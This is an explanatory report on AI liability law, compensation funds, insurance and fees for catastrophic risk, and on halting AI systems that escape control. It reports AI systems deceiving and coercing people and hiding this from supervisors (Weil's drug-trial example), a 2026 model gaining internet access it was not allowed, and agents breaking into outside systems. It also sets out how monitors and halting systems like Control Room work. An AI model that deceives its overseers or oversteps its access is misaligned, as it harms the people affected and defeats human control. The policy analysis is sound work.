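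Terrorists might have carried out the grid attack using a modified copy of a model that anyone could download. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable. He also considers a chain in which one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. In most American states, he says, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable companies, which can then claim shares from the others. The family could therefore collect from the company with the most money.

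But courts trace harm back through only so many causes. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and a system it releases too early does harm. No court would hold Meta responsible. A race like this could be one of the main causes of a disaster during a fast takeoff, and nobody could sue over the race itself.

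If a foreign intelligence service stole the model, the family could sue the developer for poor security. But Weil doubts that companies can keep out a determined state, so a court might well find that the security was reasonable. Suing the foreign state would be even harder, because courts in most countries won't hear claims against other states, with exceptions for matters such as commercial dealings. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible.

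A government might also own the system, because a takeoff would give it strong reasons to take over the leading developer. Americans can sue their government for its employees' negligence, but the Supreme Court has ruled out strict liability claims against it, and the law also bars claims over policy decisions and wartime combat. Nationalisation would therefore deprive victims of strict liability claims, which are the easiest to prove.

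Suing a government for failing to regulate is not much easier. In September 2026 an Osaka court followed a 2022 Supreme Court ruling and rejected Fukushima evacuees' claim against the Japanese state. It found a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if regulators had acted, as Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports. The court held TEPCO, the plant's operator, liable because Japan's nuclear law doesn't require proof of negligence. It awarded 103 of the 221 plaintiffs an average of about ¥870,000 (roughly $6,000 at the exchange rate of late 2022).

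That judgment came more than fifteen years after the accident, although nobody disputed whose reactors had melted down. Another group of evacuees, which won a first ruling in 2020, settled with TEPCO in August 2026 for an undisclosed sum. Their leader said the settlement was far from enough, but they "cannot endure any more exhaustion", according to Adnkronos' *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO*.

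### When the damage exceeds the developer's money

The US Department of Transportation currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, which puts a million deaths at $14.2 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, roughly an eighth of that sum.

Anthropic could not turn its $1.75 trillion valuation into cash, either. A share price is what buyers pay for a small fraction of a company on an ordinary day, and it depends on the profits they expect. After a disaster many customers would leave, and anyone buying the company's assets would know why it had to sell. TEPCO's shares haven't recovered in the fifteen years since the Fukushima disaster. The Japanese government planned to raise ¥4 trillion by selling its stake at ¥1,500 a share, but at fiscal 2025's average price of ¥615, it would get about ¥1 trillion. If an American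 developer went bankrupt, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as its chips, would also collect before the victims.

Courts would award much less than the official value of a life, but even at a tenth of that value, a million deaths would cost $1.42 trillion, about four-fifths of Anthropic's first-day value. At the same rate, the 10,000 deaths in the grid disaster would cost $14.2 billion, which a company that large could probably raise. Insurance would not fully cover even that amount, since Weil puts the largest policies at around $10 billion.

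A company that cannot pay the full damages has too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. At $14.2 million per death, the expected harm is $14.2 billion, so removing the risk would be worth up to that much to the public. But the developer cannot lose more in court than it has. If it has $1.75 trillion, its expected bill is $1.75 billion. If it would have only $100 billion left after the disaster, its expected bill is $100 million. In either case, a company that considered only its legal bills would refuse a safety measure costing $5 billion.

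Liability gives small companies the least incentive to be careful. A start-up worth $1 billion would face an expected bill of $1 million for the same risk. Developers have other reasons to be careful, since their staff would be among the victims of a large enough disaster and prosecutors might charge their executives. But liability adds little to those reasons where the harm is greatest, so Weil wants courts to make developers pay for near misses while they still can.

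### Orders to stop or delete a system

A court order may help victims when damages would not, because a company that can't pay can still switch a system off. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency can do so without hearing the other side. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get a longer order, the claimant must show, among other things, that money would not repair the harm, which is easy when the system might kill again. Judges can fine or jail people who disobey.

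Regulators have already required companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the photo app Everalbum agreed to destroy the face-recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures. Everalbum knew where its models were, but a leading developer's model might be running on several cloud companies' machines, and thieves might have a copy. Later models might also have learned from its outputs, and an order that named only the faulty model would leave them running.

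Deleting the model can also harm the victims' case. It destroys evidence, and it leaves less to pay the claims, since the model may be the company's most valuable asset. A judge could instead order the developer to stop using the model and give a sealed copy to an independent body, which would preserve the evidence and postpone the decision about deletion.

### Price-Anderson, September 11 and Fukushima

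Governments have dealt with mass harm before by replacing ordinary lawsuits with special schemes. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry owes after an accident and guarantees that money up to the cap exists. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers:

- Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
- If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.

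The total is about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. After a severe release, operators must give up most of their legal defences. No reactor owes more than $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full pool would take more than six years. Congress decides whether to pay anything beyond the cap.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families almost at once, and some families later sent back money they hadn't spent. The insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has ever used the second layer of coverage.

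Weil thinks the scheme is a poor model for AI because it moves the cost of the worst accidents from the industry to the public. He argues that this may be acceptable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but that no regulator could write rules that would do the same for AI. His objection is about preventing accidents, and a scheme that did little to prevent them could still pay victims well.

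Congress created the September 11 fund eleven days after the attacks. The fund had no cap, and taxpayers paid for it rather than an industry. Szymendera (2024), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, explains that anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue the airlines, the aircraft makers or the owner of the World Trade Center. An official called a special master set each award based on the victim's lost earnings and suffering, minus payments such as life insurance. The fund paid $7.05 billion to 5,560 claimants, an average of about $1.27 million each, and closed in December 2003.

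Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011 because people who had worked or lived near the ruins were falling ill. In many cases it would have been nearly impossible to prove what had caused a particular illness, so officials used exposure rules. Someone who did search and rescue in the first four days generally needed four hours there, while someone who only passed through Lower Manhattan and missed the dust cloud needed twenty. By the end of 2025 the reopened fund had awarded another $16.8 billion to more than 71,000 claimants, and about 900 new claims were arriving each month, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). People can claim until 2090.

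Japan had arranged cover for nuclear accidents before Fukushima, but that cover paid only ¥188.9 billion. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) lists this payment and ¥11.5 trillion in grants from a state-backed body, so the cover supplied less than 2% of the total. The government announced the grant scheme within about two months of the accident. Claims Journal (2011) reported that the trade minister denied it was a bailout, although it also protected TEPCO's bondholders.

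The state lends the money, TEPCO pays the victims, and TEPCO and the other nuclear companies repay the state over decades, partly out of electricity bills. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid ¥11.7 trillion (about $80 billion at the 2022 rate), roughly a third of it for decontamination and storing contaminated soil. The state will recover its money by fiscal 2050 if everything goes to plan, or by 2065 if TEPCO's share price and extra contributions stay where they are. These figures come from a government audit described in the Japanese news article *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They leave out interest, which taxpayers pay and which would be about ¥100 billion a year at March 2026 rates.

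Compensation at Fukushima depended heavily on where people had lived. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) implies an average of about ¥225,000 per claim for people who had left voluntarily, compared with ¥3.1 million for other individuals. Officials later widened the rules, partly because of court judgments, and by March 2026 TEPCO had paid a further ¥348 billion to about 1.37 million people. The lawsuits therefore improved compensation for people who never sued, which is a good reason to let victims go to court even when a fund exists.

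### What a fast takeoff could take away

All three schemes needed a solvent payer. At the September 11 fund's average award, compensation for a million deaths would cost about $1.27 trillion, or some 4% of a year's US output. The US government could probably borrow that much, but the awards would have to be well below the official value of a life.

A takeoff might make a country much richer, and a government able to tax AI companies could then pay compensation more easily than any government has before. But governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue if AI did most of the work, and Japan's experience with interest shows that waiting gets expensive when rates rise.

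An industry pool is less likely to survive in AI than in nuclear power. After an accident at one American reactor, the owners of the other 94 would still be selling electricity, unless the government closed those reactors too. Only a few companies build leading AI models, and a disaster caused by one would probably make the share prices of all of them fall sharply. Five developers splitting a $14.2 trillion bill equally would owe $2.84 trillion each, more than Anthropic's first-day market value.

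The schemes were also designed for events that were over. The September 11 attacks ended in a morning, and Congress still badly misjudged how long people would need the fund. If a faulty AI system were still running, or copies of it kept turning up, nobody would know how many more claims to expect. A fund with a fixed budget would have to hold money back from early claimants or risk having none left for later ones. Price-Anderson addresses this by requiring a federal court to approve a plan for prioritizing claims before payouts exceed 15% of the pool.

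Compensation also depends on finding the victims. After the Fukushima accident, TEPCO could not send claim forms to about 60,000 people, many of whom it could not locate, even though the evacuation zones were mapped. The September 11 fund estimates that more than 400,000 people breathed toxic dust in New York alone, about four times the number of claims since 2011. Both disasters happened in known places, whereas patients whose treatment went wrong because an AI agent had altered their records might be spread across many countries and might never learn that they had a claim.

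### Tran's pooled, no-fault model

Tran draws on existing compensation schemes to ask how victims in many countries could be paid. Tran recommends combining strict liability, funds that pool money from many contributors, "channelling" of all claims to a single responsible company, and agreements between states to share the largest losses, but deliberately does not design an institution. One model is the no-fault programme for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines, which covered people even in conflict zones and in countries without working courts. Another is the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, which requires at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

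The table applies the four elements to the outcomes in which at least some institutions survive.

| Element | Courts still function | People have lost control of some systems | A company or state is beyond the courts' reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Spares victims from proving fault | Same, up to the developer's assets | No use until the regime falls |
| Channelling to one company | Gives victims one address for claims | Works if that company still exists and can pay | No use |
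| Pooled fund | Pays when the developer can't | Pays, but may face new claims for years | Pays only from money held abroad |
| Sharing between states | Helps countries that have no AI developers | Helps if the worst-hit states aren't the main contributors | Could support people who escape |

Tran's model works best after a partial loss of control, because victims would not have to identify a culprit or explain how the system failed. But the amounts are far too small. The Paris Convention's €1.5 billion would pay for somewhat more than a thousand awards at the September 11 fund's average, so a fund for AI disasters would need hundreds of times as much.

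Channelling requires deciding which company should pay. A nuclear operator is a large company with a plant that can't move, but the company that deploys an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country with no money to pay claims. Sending claims to the developer instead would usually make more money available, but Tran thinks the industry is so fragmented that choosing the company may be practically impossible. Developers who give their models away might have earned nothing from the copy that caused the harm.

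Tran is most doubtful about using public money, since AI companies would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. Tran adds that slow government action may be less disastrous after an AI incident than in a pandemic or a financial crisis, which weakens the case for a state guarantee. That is reasonable for a chatbot's bad medical advice, but not in a fast takeoff, where a government that hesitated for two months might face a second disaster before it had paid anyone for the first. A state could answer the complaint about profits by charging developers for the guarantee in advance. Japan now charges its nuclear companies in a similar way, though after the fact.

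Cost sharing between states is the least likely part of a compensation scheme to happen. The Paris and Vienna Conventions on nuclear liability were not linked until the late 1980s, so victims in a member state of one had no automatic right to compensation for an accident in a member state of the other. China joined neither. An AI treaty would need to include the two countries that lead the field, and each might hesitate to pay for harm done by the other's systems.

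## Can developers be charged for a catastrophe before it happens?

Victims of a catastrophe can't collect full damages if it bankrupts the developer or shuts down the courts. Several scholars therefore want developers to pay for the risk before any catastrophe happens, much as drivers pay for car insurance in years when they don't crash. Their proposals differ on when developers would pay and who would calculate the amount.

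### Punitive damages after a near miss

Compensatory damages cover the harm a claimant suffered. Courts can add punitive damages, but normally reserve them for outrageous conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed also using punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse. The developer would then pay for both the harm and the risk it had taken.

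His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients fall ill and lose $100,000 each, or $10 million in all. The system was clearly not doing what its owners wanted, and they were lucky to learn this from a drug trial rather than a catastrophe.

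Suppose a jury decides there was a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $13 trillion, which is roughly a million deaths at the official US value of a life. The developer would then owe $1.3 billion for that risk ($13 trillion ÷ 10,000), on top of the $10 million.

This simple version gives the wrong award in most cases. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil explains his calculation, gives each claimant's punitive damages, S, as:

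S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from training or releasing the system, here $1.3 billion. CP is the claimant's compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected from the system. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

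The $1.3 billion is the charge for the whole decision to release the system, and everyone the system injures shares the money. If the developer should have expected $50 million of ordinary harm, the patients' $10 million is a fifth of that, so they would get $260 million in punitive damages. If the elasticity of their injuries was half the average, they would get $130 million.

The probability in Weil's formula is the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen when the developer trained or released the system, not the chance that this particular trial would end in disaster.

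Suppose instead that the only ordinary harm to expect was a one in ten chance of this $10 million accident. CT is then $1 million, and the patients' award rises from $1.3 billion to $13 billion. The increase makes up for the nine times in ten when a developer takes the same risk and nobody sues. However, the post is inconsistent, because it also describes CT as the harm the system has actually done. On that reading the award stays at $1.3 billion and the developer pays it only one time in ten, so on average it pays for a tenth of the risk it created.

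Rare accidents therefore require enormous awards, and a developer can pay only a limited amount. Weil calculates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there are ten. If a court could collect at most $10 billion, about the size of the largest insurance policies, covering a $13 trillion catastrophe would require at least 1,300 near misses per catastrophe. At a catastrophe risk of one in 10,000, the chance of a compensable accident beforehand would have to be about 13%. If a court could collect $100 billion, a 1.3% chance would be enough.

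Nobody knows the true ratio. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely, and suggests that regulators might then have to approve systems before release. Systems capable enough to hide their goals until they can act on them are the most worrying, because they might not cause many small accidents.

### Who would set the probability?

If a judge allowed punitive damages, a jury would set the amount after hearing experts from both sides. Weil suggests that the experts use safety tests to estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, the chance that the system was able to take it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If each chance were 1%, the probability of a catastrophe by that route would be one in 10,000. The jury could use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but not to raise the probability in hindsight.

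Juries may be bad at setting these awards, but Weil argues in Filan's interview that they only have to be right on average, because developers respond to the awards they expect. But errors average out only over many cases, and there might be just a handful. Experts could also disagree enormously about the risk. An estimate of one in a million instead of one in 10,000 would cut the charge from $1.3 billion to $13 million, so the award would depend mostly on which expert the jury believed.

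In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Foom Liability*, Robin Hanson proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra punitive damages for the risk of a fast takeoff. To limit the jury's discretion, he suggested a fixed formula that would increase the damages for each warning sign on a checklist, such as self-improvement. Weil told Filan that the formula seemed arbitrary because it weighted every item equally and many were matters of degree. Weil would accept a statutory formula if somebody found a good enough one.

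### Limits in American law

Punitive damages normally require proof of malice or recklessness. Weil wants them to apply even under strict liability.

The US Constitution is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The $1.3 billion award is 130 times the patients' losses. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and most victims of the catastrophe in Weil's calculation would be outside it. The size of the award alone is less of an obstacle, since American courts had made a hundred punitive awards of at least $100 million by the end of 2008, according to a count that Galasso and Luo cite.

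Weil doesn't expect judges to change these rules. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who are much better-known scholars, argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, and courts did not follow them. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, and Weil thinks a statute would also address much of the constitutional concern by giving companies fair warning. But fair warning may not answer the objection about people outside the case.

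### The temptation to suppress small accidents

Under Weil's proposal, a developer pays for its catastrophic risk only if somebody suffers a smaller harm and sues. It could therefore save money by preventing small accidents while leaving the larger danger alone. The formula discourages this to some extent. If a developer halves the ordinary harm it causes and does nothing about the uninsurable risk, CP and CT both fall by half and the punitive damages stay the same. But if it prevents every compensable accident, nobody can sue and it pays nothing for the risk.

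It could also lead companies to hide accidents. OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but a company would be less likely to make such an admission if it expected to pay billions as a result. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe how companies similarly bury investigation findings after cyberattacks to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence.

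An economic model by Chen and co-authors partly supports Weil. In the model, making developers pay more than the actual cost of ordinary accidents can leave society better off. But liability could not produce the ideal amount of research aimed specifically at extreme risks, and regulations that limited those risks could do better.

### Why Weil wants a statute

Weil concedes that lawsuits may move too slowly to change developers' expectations. In a hard takeoff, he expects early cases to get through the courts too late to make companies more cautious. A legislature can announce a liability rule years before the first accident, but a judge can't, because courts decide only the cases people bring to them.

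The law could in principle work without a single trial, because developers change their behaviour when they expect to have to pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, also wants the rules written in advance. In July 2026 it published a model bill for strict liability, arguing that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is held inside the developers' own laboratories.

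An early statute solves the problem of delay only if the developer believes a court will still be able to collect. A near miss during a takeoff might lead to a judgment five years later. A company that expected to be beyond the courts' reach by then, or expected nobody to be in control, would give it little weight.

### A fee for each training run

Cristian Trout, who later led the insurance report, thinks courts would estimate these risks inconsistently and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. His paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) instead proposes a government indemnity, in which the state takes on developers' liability for disasters and charges them for it in advance. Every developer training a model above a certain level of effective compute would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

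A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts would supply the probabilities. If the experts thought a run had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $13 trillion disaster, the developer would owe a fee of $1.3 billion, even if no one had been hurt.

The experts would include the developers themselves, because they know the most about their systems. Paying them for accuracy wouldn't work, since a disaster with a one in 10,000 chance will probably never happen, and if it does there may be nobody left to pay. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than the experts predicted.

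Suppose the survey asks whether the chance of a disaster is above one in 1,000. The experts typically predict that 20% will say yes, but 40% do. "Yes" is twice as common as predicted, so it scores ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.69. "No" gets 60% instead of the predicted 80%, so it scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or about −0.29.

An expert does best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. If she has seen worrying test results, she will guess that others have seen similar ones, and that colleagues who haven't will underestimate how many people are worried. She therefore expects the worried answer to be more common than people predict, and gives it. This works only if she believes that most of the others are answering honestly too.

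Developers would have a reason to lie, since lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout suggests much larger rewards for the survey, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded. But if a developer's answers affected only its rivals' fees, it would gain by exaggerating the risk.

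The method also rewards experts for honesty rather than accuracy, so if they share a mistaken belief, they will all report it. Trout says the method needs more testing in practice.

A fast takeoff would strain the schedule Trout suggests, a yearly survey of experts with prices fixed until the next one. The fee would rise with effective compute, but within months the prices would apply to models unlike any the experts had seen. If an AI system improved its own tools without a new training run, its developer would pay nothing for the improvement.

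No government could compensate anyone after an extinction, so for the largest risks the fee is in effect a tax. Trout would spend the money on safety research by matching developers' contributions, using a formula that favours projects several companies support. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave $4 million.

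### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which surviving companies help cover claims against one that fails.

Suppose a disaster costs $300 billion and the responsible developer can pay $100 billion. Its rivals would owe the other $200 billion in proportion to their own riskiness, which a formula might estimate from their compute, the size of their models and their AI revenue. A rival with 40% of the rivals' total riskiness would owe $80 billion. If the disaster had a one in 1,000 chance of happening, that rival's expected loss beforehand would be $80 million, so it could sensibly spend up to that much on making the responsible developer safer. Friedman, who was a law student when he published the plan,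 hopes companies would audit each other and share safety tools.

Companies might also take more risks if their rivals shared the cost. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has run out of money. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or pass staff and technology to a less careful owner, so he also considers setting a fixed threshold or treating the rivals' payments as loans.

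The plan does nothing unless a court first holds somebody liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Like any industry pool in AI, it would also have few members, and one disaster could weaken them all. Members would find it hardest to supervise one another during a takeoff, because a developer two months ahead would have a strong reason to keep its rivals out of its laboratories.

Rival developers would pay nothing before a disaster unless they chose to prepare for one together. Friedman suggests they might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout and colleagues also favour a mutual, citing the one American nuclear operators use. Members of a developers' mutual would pay premiums in advance and could refuse to cover a company that ignored the rules.

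### Compulsory insurance and the market in 2026

Weil would combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and require the developer to hold that much coverage before training or releasing it. An insurer that saw a one in 1,000 chance of paying out $10 billion would charge at least $10 million. A developer that underestimated the danger would still have to persuade an insurer, which would lose money if it were too optimistic. Weil would also let developers set aside enough of their own capital instead of buying insurance.

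In 2026 nobody sold AI insurance policies close to $10 billion. Trout and colleagues put the largest standalone AI policies at $50 million. These policies are mainly for businesses that use AI or build products on it. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates, though several of them, including Trout, work for a company that sells AI insurance.

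*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several insurers offered cover for false statements by AI systems, copyright claims and leaks of sensitive data. Munich Re guaranteed the performance of AI models, and Coalition paid some of the costs of responding to deepfakes. The study relied on insurers' public statements, so the actual policies may cover less.

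Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers to argue over who pays. Insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader one. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such exclusions, according to Trout and colleagues.

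Leung and colleagues found no public product that covered a failure in a leading AI model that harmed many insurers' customers at once. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn at the same time, so premiums from the other owners pay for the damage. But three developers supply more than 80% of the business market for leading models, and a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses from ordinary policies for now and cover them separately, with private insurers, a mutual, investors and the government each taking a share. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats existential risks as commercially uninsurable.

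Insurers would also struggle to set prices during a takeoff. Trout and colleagues note that claims can take a year or more to affect premiums, so they want insurers to rely on safety tests of the current system. Insurers might also withdraw, as many did from terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks. That withdrawal grounded airlines and stopped building projects until the US government intervened. If the law required cover and insurers withdrew during a takeoff, developers would have to stop, or the government would have to waive the rule or sell the cover itself.

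### Would the price arrive in time?

| Proposal | Does the price reach the developer before a fast takeoff begins? | Does it depend on a small accident first? |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | Only if a statute announces them in advance | Yes for payment; for deterrence, developers must expect one |
| Trout's indemnity | Yes, with each training run | No |
| Friedman's shared liability | Only as an expected cost, unless companies pay into a mutual | No, but rivals pay only after a disaster |
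| Compulsory insurance | Yes, if insurers sell enough cover | No |

Trout's fee and compulsory insurance do best on this test. Insurers risk their own money on the price they set, but they can cover only a small part of the possible loss. Trout's fee, which the government would charge, isn't limited in this way, but it depends on a survey that nobody can check. A government could require as much insurance as the market will sell and charge a fee for the risk beyond that.

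A fee equal to the expected loss still lets a developer go ahead if it can pay. If a training run had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $13 trillion loss, the fee would be $1.3 billion, and a company hoping to earn hundreds of billions would pay it and start training. If the chance were one in ten, the fee would be $1.3 trillion, which no developer could raise, so charging it would amount to banning the training run.

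## Could a system out of control be stopped and its effects reversed?

Engineers can usually stop a misbehaving AI system if it runs on machines they control and somebody notices in time. Stopping it is much harder once copies are running elsewhere, and even if they succeed, some of the damage remains.

Plans for an AI emergency mostly follow the steps that security teams use for cyberattacks. People detect the problem, escalate it to someone with authority to act, contain the system, restore what it damaged, and review what happened before starting up again. OpenAI went through most of these steps in September 2026.

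### A halt inside OpenAI

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and used it to ask a public chatbot for help with a search task. OpenAI's monitoring caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

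OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of hesitation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published a month earlier, set the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. If the September alert fell under this rule, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

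OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested its defences. It restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report.

In November the company announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before producing more output. A monitoring system can withdraw that permission, and the job's own code has no control over this. The software stores each permission briefly, so output can continue for up to 35 seconds after permission is withdrawn. If Control Room breaks down,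 all requests are blocked.

Those 35 seconds are a small part of the delay. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, the halt adds about 1%. Speeding up the decision would save much more time than speeding up the halt, which is a good argument for letting monitors stop jobs without waiting for a person. The Insider reports that OpenAI's monitor, itself an AI model, can now do so. However, NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out that Control Room does nothing to prevent a model from attempting something risky.

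Monitoring also takes computing power, roughly 20% as much as the systems being monitored use, by OpenAI's estimate. Automatic halts will sometimes interrupt harmless work. A company in a close race would be tempted to cut back on both.

The review stage is the least developed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to document why a leading model's reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. The company conceded that such documents can't yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. It later gave four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its internal models and records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That same week California sued the company, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80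 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Copies, dependence and rivals

September was an easy case because OpenAI owned the machines, knew which job to stop and lost little except time. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, while released models run on separate systems with their own means of taking a model down. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, notes that the risk already rises when OpenAI's staff start using a new model, because they may connect it to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages.

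A developer cannot withdraw permissions from a copy of its model on somebody else's computer. Such a copy might exist because thieves took the model or because the developer published it for anyone to download. If a thousand copies are running in twenty countries, shutting down 99% of them still leaves ten, and each of those can be copied again. Finding the copies would require the cooperation of cloud companies and governments, some of which might prefer to keep the model.

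People are reluctant to stop a system they depend on, even when they could. Suppose hospitals use one model to order drugs and schedule staff, and the people who used to do this have moved to other jobs. Switching the model off might harm more patients in the first week than leaving it on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for emergency response, counts extreme dependence as a way of losing control even when no system is hostile, because people may no longer be able to run their own infrastructure or agree to shut the AI off. A hospital can reduce the danger by keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready, but it has to pay for that even in years when nothing goes wrong.

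Rival developers are a problem even when the halt works. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. If AI were progressing at nine times the old pace, competitors would make as much progress during an 11-day pause as they used to make in more than three months.

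OpenAI held back some training for two weeks in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic considered its own guardrails good enough to prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, but said safety incidents had nothing to do with the decision. Companies that use similar training methods may produce similar faults, so stopping one system may only delay the problem until a rival builds a similar one.

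### Who raises the alarm?

A year before these incidents, the research organisation RAND examined how well prepared governments and companies were. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs were. Developers did most of the detecting, with little independent checking. The industry had not set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The confusion at OpenAI supports this last finding, since staff hesitated even though the company had a written rule.

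Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that are quick and flexible. Under their proposals, governments would agree on a definition of loss of control, consider making developers report incidents, and protect employees who speak up. The first response would be left to the developer, so the plan works only if the developer notices the problem and there is time to tell everyone else. Neither condition held in OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal in Australia, where the news took 92 days to reach the top of the government.

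A think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), has tried to give officials earlier warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to spot an approaching attack. They listed seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
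- pursuing goals that the developer did not intend
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

Researchers had already seen all seven behaviours in experiments or in real use. Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of them, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At level 1, the behaviours have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers repeated ones. At level 4, incidents are widespread, several of the behaviours occur together, and there is measurable harm.

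The incidents of 2026 fit this scale badly. Many began in training or testing, which suggests level 1, but the agents broke into outside organisations' systems, which suggests a higher level. Officials could lose days arguing about which level applies.

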